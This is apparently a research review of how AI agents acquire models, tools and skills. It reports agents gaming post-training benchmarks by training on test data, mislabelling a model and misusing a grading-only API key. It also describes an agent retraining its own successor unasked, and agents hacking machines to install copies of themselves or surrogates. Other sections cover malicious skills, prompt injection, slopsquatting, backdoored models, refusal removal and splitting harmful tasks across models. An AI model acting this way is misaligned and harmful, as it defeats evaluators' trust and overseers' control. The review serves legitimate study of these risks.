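One trick was harder to classify because Gemini 3 Pro trained the model itself but gave it a false label. It trained SmolLM3-3B on conversations in one format, then found that the scoring script would use another. It relabelled the finished model as a Qwen model so that the script would pick the format used in training, and told the user about the change in its last message.

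### A borrowed key and other violations

The abstract of the PostTrainBench paper mentions agents using API keys "they find", but in the documented case the researchers had supplied the key. Some benchmarks need an OpenAI model to grade answers, so the researchers gave agents an API key and wrote in the scoring script that it was for grading only. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was training Qwen3-4B for creative writing. About two and a half hours in, it noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with the key and switched to public datasets. After several more hours of garbled results, it used the key to have GPT-4o mini write training data anyway.

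Rank and colleagues think the agent had probably lost track of the rule. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the scaffold shortens the earlier text to make room. This explanation is plausible because the agent's window held 400,000 tokens and its runs averaged about 960,000. A direct test would be to repeat the rule throughout a run and see whether the violations stop.

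Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, though, because both this agent and Kimi K2.5 broke the rules only after legitimate attempts had repeatedly failed. Agents in the office jobs also broke the rules far more often when the official route did not work.

Training on test data was far more common than substitution. In an audit of newer agents, the judge flagged it 23 times across five agents, a count that does not separate deliberate use from carelessness. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a comment that the purpose was to overfit. Claude Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems and added "_custom" to the function names. In another run, it used a public dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval, which may have been careless rather than deliberate.

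Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, more than any other agent. Rank and colleagues concluded that more capable agents seem better at finding ways to cheat, but the evidence for this is thin. Opus 4.6 had three runs per task, while Kimi K2.5 had only one. Kimi cheated on four different benchmarks, so at least 4 of its 28 runs broke a rule. That is at least one in seven, the same rate as Opus 4.6's flags, although Kimi's average score was only 10.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

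Eight of Opus 4.6's flags were on HumanEval, where it had twelve runs. If each flag marks a separate run, two thirds of its coding runs counted as untrained, and its score of 24.7% understates how well its models could code. The score also doesn't measure how well the agent would have done if it had worked honestly.

The judge could also be wrong, as Rank and colleagues acknowledge. Its instructions were to count unclear overlap with the test as a violation, which makes false alarms more likely. But it worked from the code, so it could miss test questions in a large public dataset. It was also an OpenAI model judging other OpenAI models, and might share their blind spots.

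*BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, compares PostTrainBench's sparse setup with Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a project that gives agents supporting files and a detailed prompt. It treats the prompt as the more important difference because ambiguous instructions seem to explain other reported misbehaviour. Ambiguity could well explain the case of the test set labelled "train", but it is a less convincing explanation for Kimi's substitution, since the instructions prohibited exactly that download.

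### Why agents stall

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) examined 1,338 PostTrainBench runs and found that agents settle on a method at the start and almost never reconsider it. Agents changed the method, the source of data or the sequence of stages in only 74 of 3,557 steps (2.1%) from one training attempt to the next. The initial choice depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually trained all the weights, while Codex CLI usually trained a small add-on to the model.

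Lim and colleagues call the agents reliable executors, which seems generous. They confirmed that training had started in only 900 runs, about two-thirds of the total.

In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, Opus 4.6 closed 48.6% of the gap to the official model on three benchmarks. It closed 75.1% when it also had a journal, a library of training advice and a second agent to review its results. It followed all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about details and none of the 21 about changing its approach. When the researchers copied a run partway through and told the agent to switch to a specific method, the final score was up to 17.4 points higher than if it had carried on. When they only asked it to reconsider, it decided each time to continue as before.

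The researchers used Opus 4.6 because newer models were less dependable in early trials. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave very different results from run to run or contaminated their training data, for example by training on test data. The trials were informal, but they suggest that the problem persisted in models newer than those of early 2026.

A structured procedure doesn't always help either. *AutoTrainess* (June 2026) gave agents a set workflow for training and tested it on PostTrainBench. On AIME, which has 30 questions, GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI produced four models that answered 4 of 120 questions correctly in total without the workflow and 2 with it. The untrained models also answered 2 correctly, while the official ones answered 35. Differences of one or two questions mean little, but neither approach made real progress on hard mathematics.

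### Matching the official model

By October 2026, agents with far more computing power had caught up with an official instruction-tuned model. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight GPUs each for 104 hours, more than 300 times the GPU time of a PostTrainBench task. The agents had to turn Qwen3-4B-Base into a single model that was good at mathematics, logic, coding, general knowledge, following instructions and multi-step tasks. They could use one another's notes and models.

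| Qwen3-4B version | Tests the agents could see | Tests kept secret from them |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Official instruction-tuned model | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Official reasoning model | 80.5 | 63.0 |

These scores come from different tests, so they can't be compared with PostTrainBench's 23.2%. The secret tests matter most, because the agents could not have trained on them or tuned their model to them. The differences between the agents' model and the official instruction-tuned model are within the margin of error. The agents' model was weaker at mathematics and logic but made up for this with better results on multi-step action.

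The agents combined known methods, starting with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They then averaged the weights of models that different agents had trained. Finally, they had the combined model answer training problems several times and trained on the shortest correct answers. One agent also fixed a fault in its model, which repeated itself endlessly when it always chose the most likely next token, as most of the tests required. Reinforcement learning did not cure this, because the practice answers were generated with some randomness and so seldom got stuck. The agent then generated a quarter of the practice answers by always choosing the most likely token and added a new set of problems, which together raised the score from 49.7 to 57.3.

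The researchers made the job easier by supplying working training code, which alone brought the visible score to 36.4 with default settings. They also prevented substitution with a sandbox that kept other models out, so no judge had to check for it afterwards.

The agents could not download a teacher model, but stronger models still helped indirectly. Between 76% and 87% of the public data in each agent's first training mixture came from one dataset, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, whose answers a stronger model had written.

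The project cost about $11,800, of which only $1,074 was for the agents' own inference. This would have been poor value for a user, because the official instruction-tuned model is free and about as good, and the official reasoning model is much better.

### Making a good model worse

Another option is to download a tuned model and try to improve it. *MMPostTrainBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct, an official model that handles text, images, sound and video. Six agents each attempted eight tasks three times. In each attempt, the agent had 24 hours on eight GPUs to improve the model at one task.

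In 25 of the 48 combinations of agent and task, the average result was worse than that of the model the agent started with. Claude Opus 5 did best overall but gained only 0.73 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 3.12. Training for one ability could also damage another. One model that Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash trained improved at questions about images but lost 9.88 points on a test of reasoning about sound.

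The agents also had trouble identifying their best models. On the image task, Opus 5 submitted a model that scored 43.26%, although it had produced one that would have scored 48.63%. An audit of 48 runs flagged ten for suspected violations, including four on a test where 91.58% of the correct answers were "D". A model could do very well on that test by learning to answer "D" without watching the video.

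The results differ from those on PostTrainBench because a base model has many easy improvements left, starting with the format of its answers, whereas the developer of a tuned model has already made most of them.

Liu and colleagues also built MMResearch, a framework that keeps the original model as the candidate for submission until a new one beats it in testing. Opus 4.8 scored up to 7.75 points higher with MMResearch. But on three of the four tasks they tried, its score with the framework matched the original model's to two decimal places, most likely because it submitted that model unchanged.

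## Acquiring tools, packages, skills and specialist models

When an agent can't do part of a job, it can install a package, turn a researcher's published code into a tool, or load a skill or tool server from a registry. It may not need another language model or any training. These downloads are often small, but they bring a stranger's code and instructions into the agent's working environment.

### One request by three routes

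Suppose a pathologist asks a coding agent to sort 300 scanned tissue slides by tumour type. The slides are very large image files in a format the agent's model can't read.

To get a package, the agent remembers or looks up the name of a library that opens slide files, then runs an install command. The registry sends the library and any others it depends on. Only a few lines about progress, and perhaps a page of documentation, enter the agent's context. Some packages run setup code during installation, and all of them run code when a program uses them. This code normally has the same permissions as the agent, so if the agent can read the pathologist's saved passwords, the package can too. Once the library is installed, the agent can open the slides, but it still can't recognise a tumour.

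An agent that needs to label tissue slides could search GitHub for the code behind a paper about a model trained on tissue images. It would then copy the repository, read the instructions and parts of the source code, install the dependencies, download the weights, and write a function that takes a slide and returns a label. This can add thousands of lines to the agent's context, mostly source code and error messages. The repository's code also runs with the agent's permissions.

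A skill could supply the know-how for the job. It is a folder that must contain an instruction file and may also hold scripts, templates and reference files (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *SkillsBench*). At first the agent sees little more than the skill's name and a short description. If the agent loads the skill, its context also includes the instruction file, which might give steps such as cutting each slide into tiles and discarding the blank ones. Any scripts in the skill run with the agent's permissions.

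With a tool server, the agent reads a description of each tool, sends a request and gets back a result, without needing to see the code. A server on the pathologist's computer has the permissions of the account that started it. A remote server can't read the computer's files, but it receives whatever the agent sends, which here would be patients' slides.

### Turning research code into a tool

*LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested ToolMaker, a system built on GPT-4o that turns code repositories into tools for agents. The user supplies a one-sentence task, a link to a repository and an example input. ToolMaker installs the repository in a container (an isolated environment) and saves a snapshot. Then it reads the code, makes a plan and writes a Python function for the task. If the function crashes or gives an implausible result on the example, ToolMaker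 investigates, restores the snapshot and tries again with a summary of what went wrong.

On a set of 15 mostly medical tasks, ToolMaker built 12 correct tools at an average cost of $0.94 per tool. A tool counted as correct only if it passed every test on inputs that ToolMaker had not seen. OpenHands, a general coding agent running on the same model with similar instructions, built 3. It failed most often at installation, which went wrong on seven tasks. The hardest tool that ToolMaker built correctly trains a classifier on pathology slides. It took nine rounds of correction, partly because ToolMaker had to discover that the slides needed processing first.

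Both agents in the study had the repository, so the comparison doesn't measure how much acquisition adds. The difference between them may mostly reflect persistence, since ToolMaker took an average of 21.8 actions per tool and OpenHands 7.5. An agent without the repository would almost certainly fail where the tool depends on a trained model, because it couldn't repeat a laboratory's training on hospital images in an afternoon. The researchers also supplied the links and chose repositories they had managed to install themselves, so ToolMaker never had to search for a repository or deal with a broken one.

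Agents don't always look for specialist tools unprompted. Wölflein and colleagues mention AIDE, a machine-learning agent that was given pathology images to classify. It trained a standard image network, whereas a specialist would have started from a model made for pathology. This is a single example from 2024, but it illustrates the general limit that an agent won't search for a tool if it doesn't realise the tool would help.

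Agents can also have trouble navigating code they didn't write. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) includes 80 coding tasks in full-size repositories. In early runs, most complete failures came from agents that kept editing test files until time ran out or that edited the wrong files. These tasks involve changing a repository rather than using it as a tool, but an agent has to navigate the code in both cases.

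*Autogenesis* (2026) lists Alita, an agent that builds tools for itself as it works, at 87.27% on GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants. This score is pass@3, which counts a question as solved if at least one of three attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent, Alita's average score for a single attempt could be anywhere from about 50%, if every question has the same chance of success, to 87%, if it gets each question either always right or always wrong. *Autogenesis* also cautions that the systems it lists used different models, tools and budgets. Alita's lead over other agents therefore does not show how much building tools improves its score.

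### Specialist scientific models

Unlike most general-purpose open models, a specialist scientific model can do things that a leading closed model can't do at all. Several of ToolMaker's tasks used such models, including one that outlines structures in medical scans. Its success on 12 of 15 tasks is therefore fairly direct evidence that an agent can add an ability it lacked, at least when a person points it to the right repository.

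How a model is packaged also affects how well agents can use it. *AI for Biologists* (2026) reports that agents can use a biological model through a tool server. It also reports that a system called Paper2Agent built tools around the genomics model AlphaGenome, and that these tools outperformed general agents. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Discipline-specific Research* (2025) reports that ChemCrow, an older system that combines a language model with chemistry tools, was more accurate than GPT-4. ChemCrow's developers chose its tools, so this result is evidence about using specialist tools, not finding them.

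The same is mostly true of the main published test in biology. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on a protein design project with dual-use potential (the same skills could help or harm). Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused every task. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the rest. The table compares their average scores, out of 1, with those of 11 human experts who worked without AI help.

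| Part of the project | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Running a specialist model | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Choosing among finished designs | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Both models also named suitable specialist models in all ten attempts, so knowing what to acquire was not the obstacle. But the scores overstate how close the agents came to completing the project, because the researchers supplied correct answers from earlier steps where a later step needed them. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating success on the whole project by multiplying the rates of full success on its eight steps. This gives 2.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and zero for Claude Sonnet 4, because there was one step it never fully solved.

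Some of the weaker results reflect poor elicitation. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, averaged 0.48 on running the specialist model, but 0.96 once the researchers excluded runs in which it stopped early. Cai and colleagues concluded that language models can substantially lower the barriers to protein design, though they are inconsistent at strategy and at combining biological knowledge with tools. Both top models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better if they did not refuse the task.

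### Finding tools on demand

An agent with thousands of tools can't easily read all their descriptions. *MCP-Zero* (Fei, Zheng and Feng, 2025) collected 2,797 tools from 308 servers, and the tools' descriptions came to about 248,000 tokens. The GitHub server alone used more than 4,600 tokens to describe its 26 tools.

In MCP-Zero, the agent writes a short request when it notices that it needs something, giving the kind of server and the operation it wants. A search program compares the request with the descriptions, first of servers and then of the tools on the best-matching ones. It ranks each tool by

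score = (*s*_server × *s*_tool) × max(*s*_server, *s*_tool),

where each *s* measures how similar the request is to a description. The last factor favours a tool with one very good match. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 give a score of 0.405, while 0.67 and 0.67 give only 0.30, although the two products are almost equal. The agent can make further requests as the job goes on. If it finds nothing suitable, it falls back on what its model already knows.

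On APIBank, a test of tool use, MCP-Zero used 98% fewer tokens than an agent given all the tool descriptions at the start, while accuracy stayed high. The gain was therefore in efficiency. MCP-Zero would make the agent more capable only if the full list were too long for the model to read or distracted it from the right tool.

### Public skills help less than hand-picked ones

Li and colleagues counted about 2 million skills in public sources, including some duplicates, up from 37,000 in a January 2026 snapshot.

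Skills prepared by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% in a test of 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks, and every combination improved. Pass rates rose by 28.8 percentage points on natural science tasks but only 11.6 on software engineering tasks, possibly because models already know more about programming. With skills, MiniMax M2.7 scored 34.9%, slightly above the stronger GLM 5.1 without them.

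The researchers in that test had already put the right skills in a folder, so the agents didn't have to acquire anything. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) removed that help in stages, using 84 of the SkillsBench tasks and a collection of 34,198 public skills. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| How the agent got its skills | Pass rate | Gain over no skills |
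|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 20.0 points |
| Hand-picked, free to ignore them | 51.2% | 15.8 points |
| Hand-picked, mixed with distracting public skills | 43.5% | 8.1 points |
| Searched a collection that included the hand-picked skills | 40.1% | 4.7 points |
| Searched public skills only | 38.4% | 3.0 points |
| No skills | 35.4% | – |

Most of the benefit disappeared when agents could search only public skills, the condition closest to what they would do in practice. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 did slightly worse with public skills than with none, falling from 21.8% to 19.8% and from 20.5% to 19.7% respectively. Liu and colleagues think irrelevant skills misled the weaker models. They may be right, but with 252 runs per condition, the drops amount to about five runs and two runs, and even Claude's gain is only about eight. It is safer to conclude that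 public skills made little difference to any of the three models.

Much of the loss came from Claude's poor choices about which skills to load. When the hand-picked skills were in its folder, it loaded all of them in only 49% of runs, and it loaded any skill in just 16% of runs when it had only public ones. Search also missed relevant skills. The best method returned 65.5% of all relevant skills in its top five results, compared with 26.6% for keyword search.

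Agents did better when they could adapt what they found. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work with no hand-picked skills, Claude's pass rate rose from 57.7% to 65.5% when it searched for skills and then rewrote them to suit the task. This is the best evidence here that public skills can help an agent that has to find them. Some of the gain may come from the extra work on the task, because the agent explores the problem while it rewrites the skill.

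Even a relevant skill can make an agent perform worse. In SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks went worse with skills, sometimes because a skill prescribed an elaborate method where the agent's usual one was better. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) found similar problems in software engineering, where a skill's templates could override the task's instructions. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of planning and optimisation problems, skills written by experts raised GPT-5.4's pass rate on hard problems from 17.65% to 21.5%, but lowered it on easy ones from 62.5% to 59.8%. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that an agent can fail even after choosing the right skill, and that the wrong skill sometimes helps.

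For an agent, writing its own skills is a poor alternative to acquiring them. When Li and colleagues had three agents write skills before starting each task, the agents' pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills. The agents sometimes never opened the skills they had written, or wrote advice that was confident but wrong. ToolMaker probably avoided these problems because it started from other people's working code and ran each tool before accepting it.

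### Package names that don't exist

An agent that installs a package from memory may get the name wrong, because language models sometimes invent plausible package names. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for someone to install the package. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned in the answers did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several providers. The registries' rules block some of those names, however.

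Attackers have made little use of this so far. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malicious packages before the registries removed them.

The models in this study answered without tools, and an agent that looks up a package first would probably make fewer mistakes. But checking that a name exists offers no protection once an attacker has registered it. The install command then succeeds, so the agent no longer gets an error that could lead it to try something else.

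### Malicious skills and hidden instructions

Skills give attackers more options than packages do, because a skill's text can cause harm as well as its code. According to *MalSkillBench* (2026), attackers can put malicious content in a skill's instructions, in its scripts, or in its description to make agents more likely to choose the skill. An agent that searches by name and description relies on text that the uploader wrote.

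The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. It found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to belong to a single campaign. They posed as useful tools such as video summarisers and cryptocurrency trackers. Their instructions told the user to install a "prerequisite", which was malware that stole passwords and other data. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a June 2026 report from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, about a fake DeepSeek skill that tricked both developers and agents into running malicious installation steps.

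Snyk (2026), another security company, scanned 3,984 skills and found at least one security flaw in 1,467 of them, or 36.8%. It rated 534 skills as having a critical problem and confirmed 76 malicious payloads. Many of the flaws were careless mistakes rather than attacks, such as an API key left in the text. The article's headline, "1467 Malicious Payloads", therefore contradicts its own figures. The research version, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), leads with the 76 confirmed payloads.

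Other audits give very different rates. *ClawdPwned* covers ClawHub alone, while *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) covers two registries and *MalSkills* (2026) covers seven.

| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 (likely) | 1.9% |
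| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.3% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |

Koi's rates are high partly because it counted during a large campaign on one registry. The study with the lowest rate used a stricter standard of proof: it ran suspicious skills to see how they behaved and had experts review the results. A single actor can also shift the numbers a lot. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 54.1% of those 157 skills to one actor, all of which have since been removed. *SKILLLITE* repeats an estimate that malicious skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub, but Koi's larger count doesn't support it.

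These are shares of the skills available, but an agent's risk depends on which ones it installs. Snyk's most serious detectors flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on the registry skills.sh. An agent that picks obscure skills because their descriptions match its task would be at greater risk. ClawHub now scans uploads, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

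A skill written without malicious intent can also expose an agent to attack. Snyk found that 17.7% of the skills on ClawHub fetch content from other sources. A skill that fetches a web page may bring an attacker's hidden instructions into the agent's context, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. This attack, called prompt injection, works just as well through a package's documentation or a repository's instruction file. Another 2.9% of skills load and act on content from a remote address while they run, so whoever controls the address can change what the skill does after a reviewer has approved it. Snyk also audited a skill that installs other skills, and warned on skills.sh (2026) that the installed skills could change the agent's behaviour.

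The damage a malicious tool can do depends on what the agent can reach. According to Snyk, a skill for OpenClaw has the same access as the agent to the command line, files, saved passwords and messaging accounts. It can also alter the agent's stored memory, so its effects may outlast the task. ToolMaker's container is a partial defence because code inside it can steal only what the container holds or can reach. But the pathologist's agent needs the slides, so a malicious tool in the same container could still copy them.

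### Poisoned models

Model files can also carry ordinary malware. Some use pickle, a Python format that can hold commands as well as numbers, and the commands run when a program loads the file. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a report by the security company JFrog on about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face. Loading one of them immediately gave an attacker remote control of the computer.

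An agent can avoid malicious code in a model file by choosing a file format that stores only numbers. That doesn't help if someone has trained the model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase or image. The file then contains no malicious code for a scanner to find, and the model may pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

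## Using an open model to get round an agent's own limits

An agent could download an open model to gain an ability it lacks or to get round the limits on its own model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train their closed models to refuse some requests, keep the weights on their own servers, and can monitor an agent or cut it off. An agent running an open model could in principle use it to get round each of these limits, but the open model would usually be less capable, and the limits would still apply to the agent's own model.

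### Models without refusals

Companies protect closed models by training them to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for misuse. When a company releases a model's weights, only the trained refusals go with them. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added screening and monitoring. Critics replied that such safeguards become harder to enforce once anyone can download and alter the model.

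The trained refusals are also easy to remove. A model's tendency to refuse is stored in its weights, so anyone who has the weights can weaken it with further training or by editing them directly. An agent doesn't have to do this itself, because many people have already uploaded models modified this way.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count. It found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards among Hugging Face uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 held original altered models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends with other models and 178 datasets. Without the datasets, the total equals about 0.46% of the 2,669,509 public model repositories that *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted on 28 February 2026. GPT-5 sorted the repositories and nobody measured its error rate, so the figures are approximate.

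Other counts are lower because they rely on the uploaders' own labels. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, reports over 6,000 "abliterated" models in May, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports more than 6,500 in July, using a slightly wider set of labels. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* reports 22 million downloads of such models in 30 days, though download counts don't distinguish people from agents or from automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly.

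The supply of models altered to remove refusals grew quickly after a tool that automates the process appeared in late 2025. According to 10a Labs, uploads of these models, excluding repackaged copies, rose from about 89 a month to 338. Other users repackage each original 2.4 times on average, so deleting one account does little to make its models unavailable. Hugging Face no longer hosts an account that had published 936 compressed copies, but 10a Labs reports that other copies remain elsewhere.

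Removing a model's refusals makes it more willing to comply with requests but hardly more capable. In tests on small models, *Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) found that the simplest kind of edit raised the average score on legitimate security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50, while compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.10 to 0.47. Many of the available models are small, and 41% of the entries that 10a Labs counted have 3 to 8 billion parameters. The strongest ones can do more, but they need much more hardware. Stokel-Walker reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate test once its safeguards were removed.

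### Combining a capable model with a willing one

Someone with access to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't can sometimes do harm that they couldn't do with either model alone. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) demonstrated this with models that are now long out of date. The user splits a harmful task into a hard part that is harmless by itself and an easy part that is harmful, then gives the hard part to the capable model and the easy part to the weaker one. The user doesn't need to jailbreak the capable model, because it receives only harmless requests.

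In one experiment, researchers tried to produce programs that did a useful job but contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote sound code from a prompt that did not mention the flaw, and an open model then added the flaw. The researchers tested this on 300 pairings of a programming problem with a flaw, and GPT-4 judged the results. For comparison, they had each open model do the whole task, either in one step or in the same two steps.

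| Open model | Alone, one step | Alone, two steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus alone scored zero because it nearly always refused. The open models nearly always tried but weren't capable enough to succeed. The largest gain in the study, and the result people usually quote, was for Llama 2 70B, which scored 43% combined with Opus and about 3% alone. Mixtral gained only six points, and Llama 2 13B was apparently too weak even to make the edit reliably. A combination therefore helps most when the open model can do the harmful part of the task but not the difficult part.

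Open models have improved a lot since then, so users need this kind of help for fewer tasks. It could still matter for tasks that only the newest closed models can do.

Jones and colleagues also tested a version in which the weaker, open model wrote the harmless questions and used the closed model's answers. In effect, the open model is the agent and the closed model is one of its tools. This is a problem for any provider that judges requests one at a time, since each request may be acceptable.

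### Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2

People already switch to an open model when they can't get help from a closed one. In July 2026, Hugging Face's security staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events while investigating an intrusion by AI agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands.

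The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials referred to in it, inside the company. The intruders had less trouble with refusals because, according to ThreatDown, they were OpenAI models that OpenAI was testing with reduced cyber refusals.

Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* describes GLM-5.2 as running "without safety restrictions", but Hugging Face says it was Z.ai's official release, which keeps whatever refusals Z.ai trained into it. Switching to an ordinary open model was enough, probably because the main obstacle had been the commercial providers' filters outside the model.

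The switch also meant little loss of ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it level overall with GPT-5.2, then six months old, and level on cyber tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old.

### Whether agents do this unasked

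A security agent that met the same obstacle, and was allowed to install models on its machine, would have good reason to do what the Hugging Face staff did. So an agent that switches models after a refusal has not necessarily done anything wrong. It would be much more worrying if an agent, without being asked, fetched a model with its refusals removed to do something its own model would decline. There appears to be no published case of this.

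One possible reason is that training is meant to make the model unwilling to do the task at all, and a model that is really unwilling to write malware has no obvious reason to set up another model to write it. An outside filter is different because it can stop a model that would have been willing to help. Training can also produce a narrow refusal, where a model declines to write certain text but will still install whatever model a user names.

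The closest published case involves training a model rather than downloading one. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), the AI security lab Irregular describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent with a routine software-maintenance job fine-tuned and replaced the open models that powered both the application and future instances of itself. Nobody had told it to train a model, change any weights or install a replacement.

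Irregular also found that training started by an agent can remove a model's refusals, though the agent may not have intended this. Isaac and Gervais cite earlier research in which fine-tuning accidentally weakened refusals, even with harmless training data. An agent that retrains its own successor for some ordinary purpose could therefore make it refuse less.

### Installing a surrogate

An agent that runs on a closed model can't fully copy itself without stealing its own weights, which models struggled to do against realistic defences in RepliBench. But the agent could install an open model, called a surrogate model, to act in its place.

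*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of both kinds of copying at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. Each main run used two isolated environments on a GPU server. One held the agent and a set of model files, and the other ran a web application with a planted security flaw. The researchers prompted the agent to break into the second environment, find login details and install a complete working copy, including the weights, inference server and scaffold. A run succeeded if the new server answered requests.

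Agents built on open Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT agents could not copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead.

| Agent's model | What it copied | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen surrogate | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen surrogate | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
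| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen surrogate | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen surrogate | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen surrogate | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense in a test of capability, especially since an attacker could try again. But it raises the share of GPT-5.4's attempts that produced a working copy from 15% (12 of 82) to 33% (12 of 36). The samples are also small, so with 12 successes in 36 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

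Claude's improvement came almost entirely from the system administration that followed the hacking. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 35 of 36. Opus 4 then copied the weights across in 8 runs, started a server in 4 and got answers from it in 2. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 35, 34 and 29, so it got a large open model working in 83% of the runs in which it controlled a suitable machine. Both models are now well behind the best, and newer ones would probably do better.

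In some of the successful runs, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first environment. Air and colleagues saw this most often with Opus 4.6. The prompt had not suggested Hugging Face, so the agent chose the source itself, but the task already required it to install that model.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes, it had spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, each with a different flaw. The researchers had rented the machines and set up each one to find the next.

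### How much the Palisade result proves

The targets were easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw and none of the defences a company would normally have, such as intrusion detection. The applications also stored login details for the whole machine, which real web applications rarely do. The agents had the target's address, and the target had enough GPU memory for the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication in the wild is probably finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs.

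Outside experts made similar points in the Live Science article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described the experiment as a sequence of fairly standard intrusion tasks, and Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called it "a worm with a planner attached". The article also stresses that the researchers told the models to replicate, and the models did not decide to do so themselves.

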